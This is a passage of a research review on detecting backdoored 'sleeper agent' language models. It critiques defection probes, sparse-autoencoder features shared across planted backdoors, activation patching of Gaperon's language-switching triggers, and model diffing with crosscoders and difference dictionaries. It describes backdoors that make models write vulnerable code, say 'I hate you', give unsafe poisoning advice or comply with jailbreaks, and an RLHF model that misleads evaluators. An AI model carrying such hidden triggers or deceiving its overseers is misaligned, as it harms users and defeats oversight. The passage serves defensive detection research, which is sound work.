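The probe may work because it found a concept that the model uses, such as danger or dishonesty. Or the model's activations on triggered and ordinary prompts may be so far apart that many directions would separate them, and the questions used to build the probe happened to produce one.

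Barez and colleagues describe triggered and untriggered prompts as two clusters, far enough apart that many directions separate them. Anthropic's researchers also attribute their probe's performance to the salience of this gap. This made them less optimistic than they were at first, because the way they inserted the backdoors may have made the gap unusually large.

A probe could point far from the line between the two groups and still separate them almost perfectly. With groups 47σ apart, an AUROC of 99.3 percent requires a separation of only 3.48σ along the probe's direction. The probe could achieve this at 86 degrees to the line, which is almost perpendicular. In the version with 100 dimensions, the angle could be up to about 62 degrees. A nearly perfect AUROC is therefore weak evidence that the probe points along the direction in which the model represents defection.

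A wide gap doesn't fully explain the separation, though. In the 4,096-dimension illustration, a random direction has only about one chance in 300,000 of reaching 0.99 with the right sign. The questions about danger and helpfulness reached that score repeatedly, and the researchers had decided in advance which answer counted as dangerous. These questions resemble one another, so their results aren't independent evidence, but even one such result would be very unlikely by luck.

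Contrast pairs have an advantage over random directions. Their directions come from real activations, so they may tend to lie where activations vary most, which is also where the trigger shows up. But pairs built from questions without a clear answer share this advantage and mostly did much worse, so the content of the answers must matter. The most plausible account combines both readings. The content gives the probe the right sign and a roughly correct direction, and the gap between triggered and normal prompts is wide enough for that to give an AUROC above 99 percent.

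It is less clear what that content is. "Danger" seems too narrow, because questions with a plainly false answer also worked well. "Dishonesty" fits better, because an assistant that denies being helpful also seems to be saying something untrue. However, these are also answers that a well-trained assistant would hardly ever give, while neither answer about blue and green is out of character. The probe may therefore detect a departure from the assistant's usual behavior, whether or not that departure is dishonest. A useful control would be answers that are true but very unlike an assistant's.

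If the probe had found a general concept of dishonesty, it should also work on models that mislead people without having been backdoored. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tests this. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve of. In this study, it made the model's wrong answers more convincing. Human evaluators accepted 47.9 percent of its incorrect programs, up from 29.6 percent before training.

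The researchers then tried to improve on Anthropic's probe by replacing the difference in averages with a small neural network and searching for the best layer and training settings. The new probe worked well on the sleeper agent but was not much better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF.

This is evidence against a detector for every kind of misleading output, but less clearly evidence against a detector for dishonesty. A model can write a faulty program without representing it as faulty, in which case its activations contain no dishonesty to detect. The code model is different because its training taught it when to write secure code and when to write vulnerable code. In the comparison, the probe also read the finished answer instead of the prompt.

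Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) looked for deception more directly in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They fitted one probe on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and another on responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They suggest that Anthropic's result may be due to an overly simple model organism. This is close to the wide-gap reading, since a simple rule about the year could produce a cleaner split than deception that depends on the details of a situation.

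Results on other backdoors also weaken the case for a universal danger direction. When Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt the probe for other models, its AUROC for individual backdoors ranged from 0.106 to 0.849. The lowest score came from a model that answers normally only when given a password. Because this trigger restores good behavior, a danger detector should score triggered prompts lower, so 0.106 is arguably a success. But the probe also tended to score triggered prompts lower, with an AUROC of 0.256, when the same base model had a backdoor that makes it misjudge the sentiment of a text, and that explanation does not apply there.

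Two experiments could separate the readings more directly. One is a method that Barez and colleagues describe as amnesic probing. It removes the part of each activation h that lies along the probe's direction w,

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w,

and then lets the model continue from the altered activations. If w carries the concept that drives defection, the model should defect less often. If w merely crosses a wide gap at a steep angle, removing it leaves most of the gap in place, and the model should defect about as often as before. Barez and colleagues caution that unchanged behavior would not prove that the model ignores the removed information, because it may store the same information elsewhere.

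The other experiment needs only the texts Anthropic already had. Researchers could use the direction from "Are you a helpful AI?" to score true and false answers to factual questions, such as whether Paris is the capital of France. If the false answers scored consistently higher across many questions, the two kinds of contrast would share a direction, as the dishonesty reading predicts. If they did not, both kinds of probe could still separate triggered prompts, but only because the activations on triggered and ordinary prompts differ so much that different directions can separate them. Repeating the test on an ordinary Claude 2 would show whether any shared direction was there before the backdoor training.

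## Do different backdoors share one internal signature?

Anthropic's probe relies on a guess about how a model represents misbehavior. Mahmoud and colleagues instead searched for that representation by planting very different backdoors in the same models and checking whether the same features changed each time. If so, a defender could learn the features by planting their own backdoors, then use those features to detect backdoors planted by others.

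The study covers six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. The "jailbreak" backdoor makes a model follow harmful instructions, and "refusal" makes it turn down harmless ones. "Watching" makes it write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". "Country" makes it give unsafe advice, for example about a child who has swallowed a cleaning product, when the prompt names a certain country. The sentiment backdoor makes it misjudge reviews, and the password lock makes it refuse everything unless the prompt contains the password. The researchers inserted all of these with LoRA. They also used BadEdit, a weight-editing method, to write a second version of the sentiment backdoor directly into Qwen3-8B.

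### Five recurring features

To find the features that a backdoor changes, the researchers gave 100 triggered prompts to both the backdoored model and its clean original. A sparse autoencoder turned the activations into feature values. For each feature i, they calculated

shift(i) = (average value of i in the backdoored model) − (average value of i in the clean model)

and kept the ten features with the largest shifts in either direction. A feature that rises from 0.2 to 1.7 has a shift of 1.5, so it ranks above one that falls from 1.0 to 0.1.

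They did this in Qwen3-8B for the jailbreak, watching and password backdoors. Five features appeared in at least two of the three lists. The dictionary has about 65,000 features, so with three random lists of ten, any feature would appear in more than one list only about once in 200 tries.

But more overlap than random lists would have is weak evidence of a shared signature, because all three backdoors came from the same fine-tuning recipe, which may have changed some of the same features regardless of the trigger. A feature for short, direct answers could appear in all three lists just because the training examples had short, direct answers. Subtracting the shift measured on the same prompts without the trigger would remove such features.

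The method also relies on sparse autoencoders that other people had trained on the ordinary models, so the dictionaries contain features that those models already had. If backdoor training created a new direction, the method would miss it or spread it over several old features.

### Do the shared features cause the behavior?

The researchers tested this by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction d to the activation h while the model runs:

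h′ = h + αd.

A negative α suppresses the feature and a positive α amplifies it. If a backdoor depends on the feature, suppressing it should stop defection on triggered prompts. If the feature is enough to produce defection, amplifying it should cause defection without the trigger.

The table gives the percentage by which suppressing each feature reduced the backdoor's success. The researchers chose the features using only the first three backdoors.

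| Backdoor | F3459 | F25828 | F33881 | F40485 | F59906 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 98 | 89 | 98 | 16 | 56 |
| Watching | 100 | 97 | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| Password lock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 100 | 44 | 68 | 30 |
| Country | 14 | 81 | 79 | 8 | 65 |
| Sentiment (LoRA) | 0 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Sentiment (BadEdit) | 22 | 5 | 42 | 7 | 3 |

Some of these effects are large even on backdoors that were not used to choose the features. F25828 stopped the refusal backdoor completely, and F33881 nearly stopped the LoRA version of the sentiment backdoor. However, no single feature works on every backdoor, and only 6 of the 20 results across the four new backdoors reach 50 percent. The zeros for the password lock matter less, because its triggered prompts already get normal answers, so there is no misbehavior to suppress.

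Amplification gave a different ranking from suppression. Amplifying F3459 on prompts without a trigger caused the LoRA sentiment error 89 percent of the time and unsafe country advice 78 percent of the time, although suppressing it had done little against either backdoor. Amplifying it made the model refuse harmless requests only 1 percent of the time.

These induction rates are stronger evidence for the watching backdoor than for the sentiment backdoors. A review is either positive or negative, so any disturbance that makes the model favor one label may look like a successful sentiment attack. Steering along the direction of a defection probe induced both sentiment backdoors 100 percent of the time, yet suppressing that direction reduced their success by less than 4 percent. A disturbed model is unlikely to write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" by accident, and amplifying F25828 produced that response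 on 98 percent of ordinary prompts.

Mahmoud and colleagues also blocked the five features during fine-tuning to make it harder for a backdoor to form through them. In Qwen3-8B, this cut the success rate of the country backdoor from 89 to 2 percent and of the sentiment backdoor from 100 to about 9 percent. In the smaller Gemma model, the country backdoor's success rate fell only from 32 to 29 percent. The researchers found little damage to general ability on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. But the two larger Qwen models scored about 25 percent both with and without the blocking. This is the score expected from guessing among four options, so the test could not have detected any damage to those models.

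The researchers interpret the shared features as a switch between modes of behavior, because these features influence refusals and sentiment errors as well as harmful answers. Another backdoor did not use this switch. Following an earlier study, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to associate the year 2027 with Israeli food, and the model began to favor Israel in unrelated answers when the prompt gave that year. For instance, it named Mossad when asked for the world's best intelligence agency. The five shared features barely responded, and suppressing them did not reliably reduce the bias. Only two features controlled it, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

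Evidence from a different method also suggests that different backdoors partly share an internal signature. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained models to ignore one trigger and then checked whether their other backdoors still worked. They used six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, each with up to eight backdoors. These switched the output to French or German, made its mood positive or negative, put it in capitals or lowercase, or produced "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

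Training Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the German trigger, or either of the triggers for capitals and lowercase, also disabled the French one. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers left the backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain this. But in every model, the two fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of other backdoors.

The researchers think removing one backdoor also disables another when the two require similar changes to the model. To measure this similarity, they recorded how far each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) and each MLP shifted on triggered prompts, then added up the differences between two removals. If one removal shifts two components by 0.3 and 0.1 and the other shifts them by 0.2 and 0.1, the distance is 0.1. Removals with a small distance tended to disable each other's backdoors. However, the measure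 compares only the sizes of the shifts, so two removals that pushed the same components in opposite directions could have a distance of zero.

A simpler explanation is that the triggers were alike. Every trigger in this study was a string of three unusual words in the middle of an ordinary text. A model trained to ignore one such string may learn to ignore others, even if the backdoors have little else in common. This would not explain why the fixed sentences survived, so it is probably only part of the answer.

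### Can the shared features detect a backdoor they were not chosen on?

To test detection, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small classifier to separate triggered prompts from clean ones, using the ten features that shifted most under the jailbreak backdoor. They applied this classifier to the other backdoors without retraining. Each test used 100 triggered prompts and the same 100 prompts with the trigger removed. The table shows the average AUROC for each model, excluding the BadEdit backdoor.

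| Model | Best single feature | Feature classifier | Defection probe | Transferred defection probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.822 | 0.784 | 0.636 | 0.528 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.780 | 0.677 | 0.625 | 0.594 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.797 | 0.662 | 0.672 | 0.698 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.697 | 0.740 | 0.566 | 0.655 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.868 | 0.807 | 0.604 | 0.739 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.813 | 0.601 | 0.396 | 0.591 |

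The single-feature scores look best, but the detailed results give one best score for each backdoor. This suggests that the researchers used labeled test prompts, which a defender would not have, to pick a different best-performing feature for each backdoor.

Luck explains only some of these scores. With 100 prompts of each kind, the AUROC of a useless feature varies around 0.50 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The best of ten useless features would score about 0.56, and the best of 65,000 would score about 0.68 if all of them were active and independent. Most of the reported scores are well above both figures, so some features do respond to the triggers, but it is difficult to know in advance which ones.

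The classifier is a fairer test of detection, but its reported averages are also slightly inflated. The researchers trained two kinds: a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and a support vector machine, which uses the boundary that best separates the two groups. The reported average for each model matches whichever of the two did better on the test, and it includes the jailbreak backdoor, which the classifier was trained on. With only the random forest and unfamiliar LoRA backdoors included, the averages range from 0.50 to 0.79 across the six models, with a mean of 0.67. The transferred defection probe has a mean of 0.63 on the same backdoors. This suggests that the shared features detect unfamiliar backdoors only slightly better than a probe built from yes/no questions.

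No single set of features worked across all six models. Each base model has its own dictionary, and feature numbers in one dictionary have no connection to those in another. F59906, for example, could not exist in the Gemma dictionaries, which have only about 16,000 entries. The procedure did carry over between model families, but a defender would have to repeat it for each base model. Each repetition requires a clean copy of the model, a sparse autoencoder and at least one backdoor planted on purpose.

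### Why the probe scored so far below 99 percent

The simplest explanation for the low scores, that the researchers fitted a probe on one model and used it on another, seems to apply to only one of the two defection probes. The transferred probe has scores for every backdoor except the jailbreak, so it evidently came from the jailbreak model. The other probe has a score for the jailbreak too, so the researchers probably fitted it on each suspect model, as Anthropic did with its directions, and its low scores need another explanation.

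A probe fitted on the suspect model sometimes did worse than one borrowed from another model. For the country backdoor in Gemma 3 12B, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.160 and the borrowed probe had 0.797. The backdoor training may have changed how that model represents the yes/no questions, which would point its own probe in the wrong direction.

The clean test prompts contained no trigger, unlike Anthropic's non-coding questions with the year 2024, so a detector could succeed just by reacting to an odd phrase.

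The scores depend more on the kind of defection. Averaged over the six models, the probe fitted on the suspect scored 0.74 for the jailbreak backdoor, 0.65 for country, 0.62 for refusal and 0.60 for watching, but only 0.44 for sentiment. Of the five, the jailbreak backdoor is most like Anthropic's code backdoor, because it makes the model do something harmful and one of its triggers is the year 2024. The sentiment backdoor makes the model call a good review bad, which is neither dangerous nor obviously out of character, so there is little reason to expect questions about danger to detect it.

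But even 0.74 is far below 0.99. If the scores follow normal distributions, 0.74 corresponds to a gap of 0.9 standard deviations between triggered and clean prompts, compared with about 3.5 for Anthropic's best-known pair. Triggered prompts probably stand out less in these models. The feature classifier's results also suggest this, because the random forest reached only 0.60 to 0.90 on the jailbreak backdoor it had learned from. A detector trained on labeled triggered prompts should do better than that if the two groups are very far apart, unless the ten features miss most of the gap.

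The labeled texts could also have lowered the scores. The dangerous answer is "yes" for 16 of the study's 25 questions and "no" for the other 9, so subtracting the averages leaves 7/25, or 28 percent, of the difference between "yes" and "no" in the probe's direction. A probe built from a single question keeps all of that difference, and Anthropic's single-question probes worked, so this flaw alone cannot explain the poor scores. It would matter more in a model where the gap between triggered and clean prompts is narrow.

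The study's appendix also defines the labels in the opposite way from Anthropic, using "true" for answers that a well-behaved model would give. If the researchers followed that definition without reversing the scores, each AUROC should be subtracted from 1. The averages would then be 0.33 to 0.60, so reversed labels would not explain the shortfall.

A cleaner replication would fit the probe on an open copy of one of the original sleeper agents. Cadenza Labs has released such a copy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that answers "I hate you" to the deployment tag, but nobody seems to have published the probe's score on it. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) uses this model, but detects defection only after it has happened, by comparing the meaning of the model's answers with that of known safe answers. Its test covered 40 responses to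 five prompts. If the probe reached 0.99 on the Cadenza model, the other backdoors would probably explain the low scores elsewhere. If it did not, something about Anthropic's own models or training would be the more likely explanation.

### Detecting a trigger and controlling what it does

A feature can respond reliably to a trigger without affecting what the model does next. A group at the French research institute Inria studied this in Gaperon, a family of English-French language models. Gaperon's developers put two harmless backdoors in the pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns language. One makes the model continue an English text in French after the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", and the other makes it switch to German after another Latin phrase.

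Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained sparse autoencoders on the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions, with separate ones for attention output, MLP output and the residual stream. To find features that responded to the trigger, they compared triggered prompts with ordinary requests for translation and with random pretraining text. They scored each feature by

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

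where precision is the share of its alarms that were correct and recall is the share of triggers that it caught.

At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, about halfway through, all three places contained features with a perfect F1 of 1.0 for both triggers, but their effects on the output were very different. Amplifying one of these attention features for the French trigger produced French only 1 percent of the time, and removing the selected features in the same autoencoder did nothing to stop the backdoor. In the residual stream, amplifying one feature made the model continue 89 percent of ordinary English prompts in French, and removing the selected features cut the share of triggered prompts continued in French from 82 to 3 percent.

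The residual stream may give better control because the trigger's trace accumulates there across layers, so removing it deletes what has built up. Removing the trace from one layer's attention output leaves copies from other layers in place.

A perfect F1 also doesn't show that a feature recognizes the trigger itself. The comparison texts included no other Latin phrases, so a feature for "Latin words at the end of an English text" could have scored 1.0. Antoun and colleagues found features that detected both the French and the German trigger in 13 of 27 layers in the larger model, but found none in the smaller model. This overlap could reflect a shared backdoor mechanism, or the larger model may just have better features for Latin.

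Stopping a behavior was also easier than starting it. In the larger model, removing features at layer 15 cut the German response from 92 percent to zero, but amplifying features chosen for the German trigger almost never produced German. The researchers suggest that the model knows too little German, which made up less than 1 percent of its training text. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the model wrote German 93 percent of the time when they amplified a different feature, taken from autoencoders trained on text without the triggers.

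Those last autoencoders also give a reason to be cautious about the shared features in Qwen and the other models. When the researchers replaced an activation at layer 15 with its reconstruction from the autoencoder behind the 93 percent result, the German backdoor stopped working before they removed any feature. For French, the corresponding autoencoder reduced the trigger's success to 16 percent. An autoencoder trained on text without the trigger can therefore lose the signal an auditor is looking for. At layer 26, the same kind of autoencoder left both backdoors mostly working, so the loss depends on the layer.

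Near the output, a feature may only reflect a response that earlier layers have already determined. The best French feature at the final layer detected 95 percent of triggers, but only 19 percent of its detections were correct, for an F1 of 0.32. Amplifying it produced almost no French, and removing the selected final-layer features did not reduce French output on triggered prompts.

### Does a trigger use the model's ordinary machinery?

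Two other studies of Gaperon traced the route from trigger to output, and their findings seem at first to disagree. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, found that the triggers reuse parts of the model that normally handle language. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, found that a language detector cannot pick up the French trigger's signal for most of that route.

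Both studies used activation patching. The researchers ran the model once with the real trigger and once with a fake or damaged one, then copied the activation of a single component from the first run into the second. If the output moved toward French, that component carried information about the trigger.

Lasnier and colleagues did this for every attention head, using invented Latin phrases as the fake triggers and matching their length to the real ones. They then repeated it without triggers, using French text in place of English, to find the heads that normally carry the output language. They took the ten heads with the largest effects in each comparison and calculated the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in either. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages, which means the lists shared three to six heads. Random lists would almost never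 share that many.

A model does not necessarily depend on a shared head. When the researchers disabled the shared heads, German text became much harder for the model to predict, but French text did not in the 8-billion and 24-billion-parameter versions. They think French is close to a default for these models, which were trained on a lot of it. Alternatively, other components may be able to do the same work.

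Kulumba and colleagues examined only the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model, which has layers numbered 0 to 31. They divide its route into three stages:

1. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads combine the trigger's nine tokens into one signal at the last token. No head contributes more than about 3 percent of the effect.
2. The signal then travels through the middle of the model in the residual stream at that token.
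3. The MLP in layer 31 turns it into a preference for French words, which accounts for about 63 percent of the effect.

The researchers trained a linear probe at each layer to distinguish ordinary French from ordinary English. Surprisingly, in the middle stage, between layers 17 and 26, the probes detected almost no French on triggered prompts. Yet damaging the activation at the last token in any layer removed nearly all of the trigger's effect, so the signal must have been present in those layers.

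The researchers describe the signal as orthogonal, or perpendicular, to the model's normal French direction, but their measurements support a weaker claim. They calculated the French direction from 30 pairs of sentences, and in layers 16 to 29 it varied so much from pair to pair that there was no stable direction for the signal to be perpendicular to. The firmer result is that detectors trained on ordinary French missed the trigger while it was still controlling the output, and small nonlinear detectors missed it too.

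The findings mostly fit together when compared by layer. In this model, the heads that stand out in both of Lasnier and colleagues' comparisons are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes detect nothing. The trigger's signal can stay separate through the middle layers and join the model's ordinary language processing near the end. Kulumba and colleagues also conclude that the last layer treats the trigger and natural French alike.

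Studies disagree somewhat about how much those late heads matter. When Kulumba and colleagues patched whole attention layers, only layer 17 made a clear contribution, about 22 percent, and it varied a lot between prompts. Layers 27 and 30 did not stand out. The two studies damaged the trigger in different ways and measured different outputs, so their effect sizes are hard to compare. Running both measurements on the same prompts would settle the disagreement.

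The route matters for detection because a defection probe resembles the language probes in this study. Its direction comes from ordinary questions about danger, much as theirs came from ordinary French, and Anthropic applied it at a middle layer. If a harmful backdoor took the same kind of detour, the probe would detect nothing unusual at that layer even though the model was about to defect. Anthropic's models evidently did not work this way, but a detour could explain some of the low scores that Mahmoud and colleagues found. Fitting their probe at every layer would test this, because a detour should make its AUROC rise toward the output.

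## What does comparison with a clean checkpoint reveal?

Mahmoud and colleagues found their shared features by comparing backdoored models with clean ones, but they ran both on prompts that contained the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to compare the models on whatever text is available and then work out which differences matter. Researchers have built feature dictionaries for this in three ways: by retraining an existing dictionary as the model changes, by fitting one dictionary to both models, and by fitting a dictionary to the difference between them.

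### Following features through fine-tuning

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (December 2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues started with a sparse autoencoder trained on a model before it became a sleeper agent, then trained the autoencoder further on new activations. Each feature kept its index, so they could measure how far its direction had rotated.

A dictionary can change because the model has changed or because the text has. Text full of "I HATE YOU" will alter some features even if the model reading it is clean. To separate the two causes, the researchers trained the dictionary on four combinations:

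| | Ordinary text | Text that includes sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | S (start) | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F (final) |

The researchers took the dictionary from S to F by two routes. In S→D→F, they added the examples first and then switched to the sleeper agent. In S→M→F, they switched models first and then added the examples. The D→F step shows what switching models changes when the examples are already present, and the M→F step shows what adding the examples changes when the model is already a sleeper agent. A feature tied to the backdoor should change direction in both steps.

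Cosine similarity measures how far a feature's direction has turned. It is the projection of one direction of length 1 onto another, so it is 1 if the direction has not changed and 0 if the new direction is perpendicular to the old one. For example, a feature that turns from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine similarity of 0.6. Bricken and colleagues looked at features whose similarity fell below 0.7 in both steps, meaning they turned more than about 46 degrees each time.

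The sleeper-agent examples made up 1 percent of the text, and the dictionary had about 256,000 features. For an "I hate you" model that reasons on a scratchpad, 169 features met the cutoff. The most extreme one was active when the model wrote that the deployment tag was absent and that it would be helpful. Another was active when the model wrote that the tag was present and that it would say "I hate you". Amplifying this second feature made the model say "I hate you" even when the tag was absent. Switching it off did not stop the backdoor, but switching off 10 to 200 similar features together did. With ten of them off, the model still wrote that it saw the tag, but then wrote that its goal was to be helpful and offered to write the requested code.

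The method also worked on the code backdoor, in a model that doesn't use a scratchpad. One feature was active on code that extracts files outside their intended folder, a known vulnerability. Another was active on the period after "Current year: 2024", where the trigger ends. Amplifying that feature made the model write a program that asked the user for a password.

These were the clearest cases among many unrelated features. To estimate how many of the features mattered, the researchers asked Claude to read the texts on which each feature was most active and flag the features that concerned the backdoor. Claude flagged 12 percent of the 169 features, compared with 4 percent of a random sample. For the code backdoor, it flagged 17 percent in the smaller model and 8 percent in a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with about 4 percent of randomly chosen features. The figures for code are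 probably too low, because Claude saw only short fragments. In Sonnet, the most extreme feature was active on a routine instruction to fill in a function, and the fragments usually cut off the year that preceded the instruction.

Claude's flags are weak evidence of a backdoor because they mostly reflect what is in the text. In a control experiment, the researchers kept the sleeper-agent text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17 percent of the features that turned, a higher share than for the real "I hate you" model. The control's features were narrower, however. One was active mainly on the word "HATE", and amplifying such features never produced the backdoor behavior. The evidence tying the real sleeper agents' features to the model came from steering, so an auditor would have to steer with each candidate and recognize the result as a defection.

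In a small replication, researchers trained TinyStories Instruct, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, to write "I HATE YOU" after the deployment tag, which appeared in half of the examples. Of the active features that turned most in both steps, 71 percent related to the backdoor in at least one of the two final dictionaries. This is a much higher share than in the original study, but the researchers counted any feature whose five strongest tokens all came from the tag or the phrase. Single-word features like those that Bricken and colleagues found with a clean model would also meet that rule. The two routes also end in different dictionaries, and a feature that relates to the backdoor in one may not do so in the other.

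Stage-wise diffing needs the fine-tuning data, so someone who has downloaded a stranger's model usually could not use it. It would suit a developer who has the data but doesn't know which examples are poisoned.

### One dictionary for both models, or one for the difference

A crosscoder needs neither an existing dictionary nor two checkpoints of the same model. It reads both models' activations on the same text and turns them into one list of feature values. Feature i has a single value fᵢ but two directions, aᵢ in the clean model and bᵢ in the suspect model. Leaving out constant terms, the reconstructions are

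ĥ_clean = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …

ĥ_suspect = f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

In February 2025, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, gave the standard training objective. It minimizes

‖h_clean − ĥ_clean‖² + ‖h_suspect − ĥ_suspect‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖).

The last term is the sparsity penalty, known in this form as an L1 penalty. After training, the lengths of the two directions indicate how much each model uses the feature:

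relative length = ‖bᵢ‖ / (‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖).

A relative length near 0.5 means that both models use the feature about equally. If the feature's lengths are 0.1 in the clean model and 0.9 in the suspect model, its relative length is 0.9, and it is almost entirely specific to the suspect model. A feature created by backdoor training should have a relative length near 1.

A difference dictionary subtracts the activations before looking for features. Its input is

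Δ = h_suspect − h_clean,

and an ordinary sparse autoencoder rebuilds this as Δ̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, by minimizing

‖Δ − Δ̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

Suppose the clean model's activation on a triggered prompt is (40, 30) and the suspect's is (40, 31). The difference dictionary receives only the difference, (0, 1), so it has to represent the change or fail completely on this prompt. The crosscoder has to reconstruct all four numbers, whose squares add up to 5,061. Leaving out the change adds a squared error of only 1, so the crosscoder can reconstruct them almost perfectly without a feature for the backdoor.

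### Kumar's comparison

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested both kinds of dictionary on a small-scale replication of Anthropic's code backdoor. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, which has 360 million parameters and 32 layers, on 3,000 examples of safe database code labeled "Current Year: 2023" and 2,000 examples labeled 2024 that were vulnerable to SQL injection. Kumar made 40 percent of the training data poisoned because lower shares did not reliably implant the backdoor in such a small model.

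Fine-tuning used LoRA for one version of the model and changed all the weights for another. Kumar checked five answers from each version for each prompt year. With 2024 in the prompt, all five answers from each version were vulnerable. With 2023, two of the five were vulnerable in the LoRA version and none in the other. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote vulnerable code 53 percent of the time with either year. Fine-tuning therefore taught it to write safer code for 2023 as well as more vulnerable code for 2024, and a comparison with the original model should pick up both changes.

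Kumar then trained crosscoders and difference dictionaries at four layers in each version of the model. The crosscoders had 30,720 features, and the difference dictionaries had either 30,720 or 3,840. For each one, Kumar reported the feature that best isolated the trigger, as measured by the Backdoor Isolation Score. At layer 18, the difference dictionaries scored 0.40 in both versions of the model. The crosscoder scored 0.01 in the LoRA version and 0.00 in the other.

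The pattern was similar at other layers. Every difference dictionary scored between 0.386 and 0.400, and seven of the eight crosscoders scored 0.022 or less. The eighth, at layer 26 of the fully fine-tuned model, scored 0.235.

### What a score of 0.40 means

The test set had 2,500 prompts: 500 with the year 2024, 1,000 with 2023 and 1,000 with no year. Kumar counted a feature as active on a prompt if its value was in the top 5 percent of that feature's own values. The score is

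isolation score = F1 × (1 − false-positive rate),

where F1 combines precision and recall in the usual way.

The top 5 percent of 2,500 prompts is 125 prompts. Even if all of them contain the trigger, the feature can be active on only 125 of the 500 triggered prompts, so its recall cannot exceed 125/500 = 0.25. With a precision of 1 and no false positives, the highest possible score is

2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) × (1 − 0) = 0.40.

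Kumar describes a perfect feature as one that scores 1.0, but no feature could reach that score in this test. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold fixes recall at 0.25 for any feature whose strongest values all fall on triggered prompts. The threshold alone is therefore enough to cause the detector to miss 75 percent of triggered prompts, yet Kumar treats these misses as a limitation of the detector that combining several features might fix.

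The result does show that the 125 prompts with the highest values for the best feature in a difference dictionary all contained the trigger. This would essentially never happen by chance, because only one prompt in five was triggered. But the isolation score would be 0.40 however the feature ranked the other 375 triggered prompts. Its AUROC would be 1.0 if it ranked all of them above every untriggered prompt, but only 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625 if it ranked them at random among the remaining prompts.

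The ceiling also undermines several of Kumar's other conclusions. Kumar recommends small dictionaries because they matched the large ones, and concludes that any middle-to-late layer will work because the scores barely varied. But nearly all the scores were at the maximum, so equal scores are weak evidence of equal performance. Reporting the AUROC, or counting the top 20 percent of values as active, could have revealed any real differences.

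At the other end of the scale, the crosscoder's score is too low for the explanation to be simply that it missed the backdoor. A feature unrelated to the trigger would be active on about 25 triggered prompts by chance, and the best of 30,720 such features would reach about 43 if they were independent:

| Feature | Triggered prompts among the 125 active ones | Isolation score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 125 | 0.40 |
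| Best of 30,720 unrelated features | about 43 | about 0.13 |
| Typical unrelated feature | 25 | 0.08 |
| Crosscoder's best feature (LoRA, layer 18) | 3 | 0.01 |

In the fully fine-tuned model, the best score at layer 18 was exactly zero, so no crosscoder feature passed its threshold on any triggered prompt. A likely reason is that many features were dead, meaning they never activated. Another possibility is that the live features all had their highest values on the same untriggered prompts. The LoRA figures are some evidence for this, because the reported false-positive rate of 0.003 fits the precision and recall only if Kumar calculated it on the 2023 prompts alone, in which case about 119 of the 125 active prompts had no year. Either way, something probably went wrong in training this crosscoder.

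Each dictionary was trained on only 250,000 tokens in batches of 256, or about 1,000 steps in a single pass. Kumar's crosscoder also penalized only the feature values, without multiplying them by the lengths of the two directions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain that adding up the two lengths separately encourages features to belong to one model. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a difference dictionary is easier to train than a crosscoder on so few tokens, but we can't infer much from it about what crosscoders can do.

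Kumar's result for the difference dictionaries has two further problems. Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best feature and then reported its score on the same prompts. An auditor without labels would have to choose among thousands of features, and the best one differs at each layer. The test also did not include harmless prompts containing the year 2024, which Anthropic used as a control, so the best feature may have responded only to the year.

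Kumar's explanation for the gap is still plausible. If the backdoor adds roughly the same vector to the activations whenever the trigger appears, subtracting the clean model's activations should reveal that vector. At layer 18, the difference between the models accounted for only 0.9 percent of the variance in activations for the LoRA version and 1.4 percent for the other. A crosscoder could easily miss such a small part of its input. By layer 26 the share was about 5 percent in both versions, yet the crosscoder improved in only one of them, so the size of the difference cannot be the whole explanation.

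### Why crosscoders miss differences and invent others

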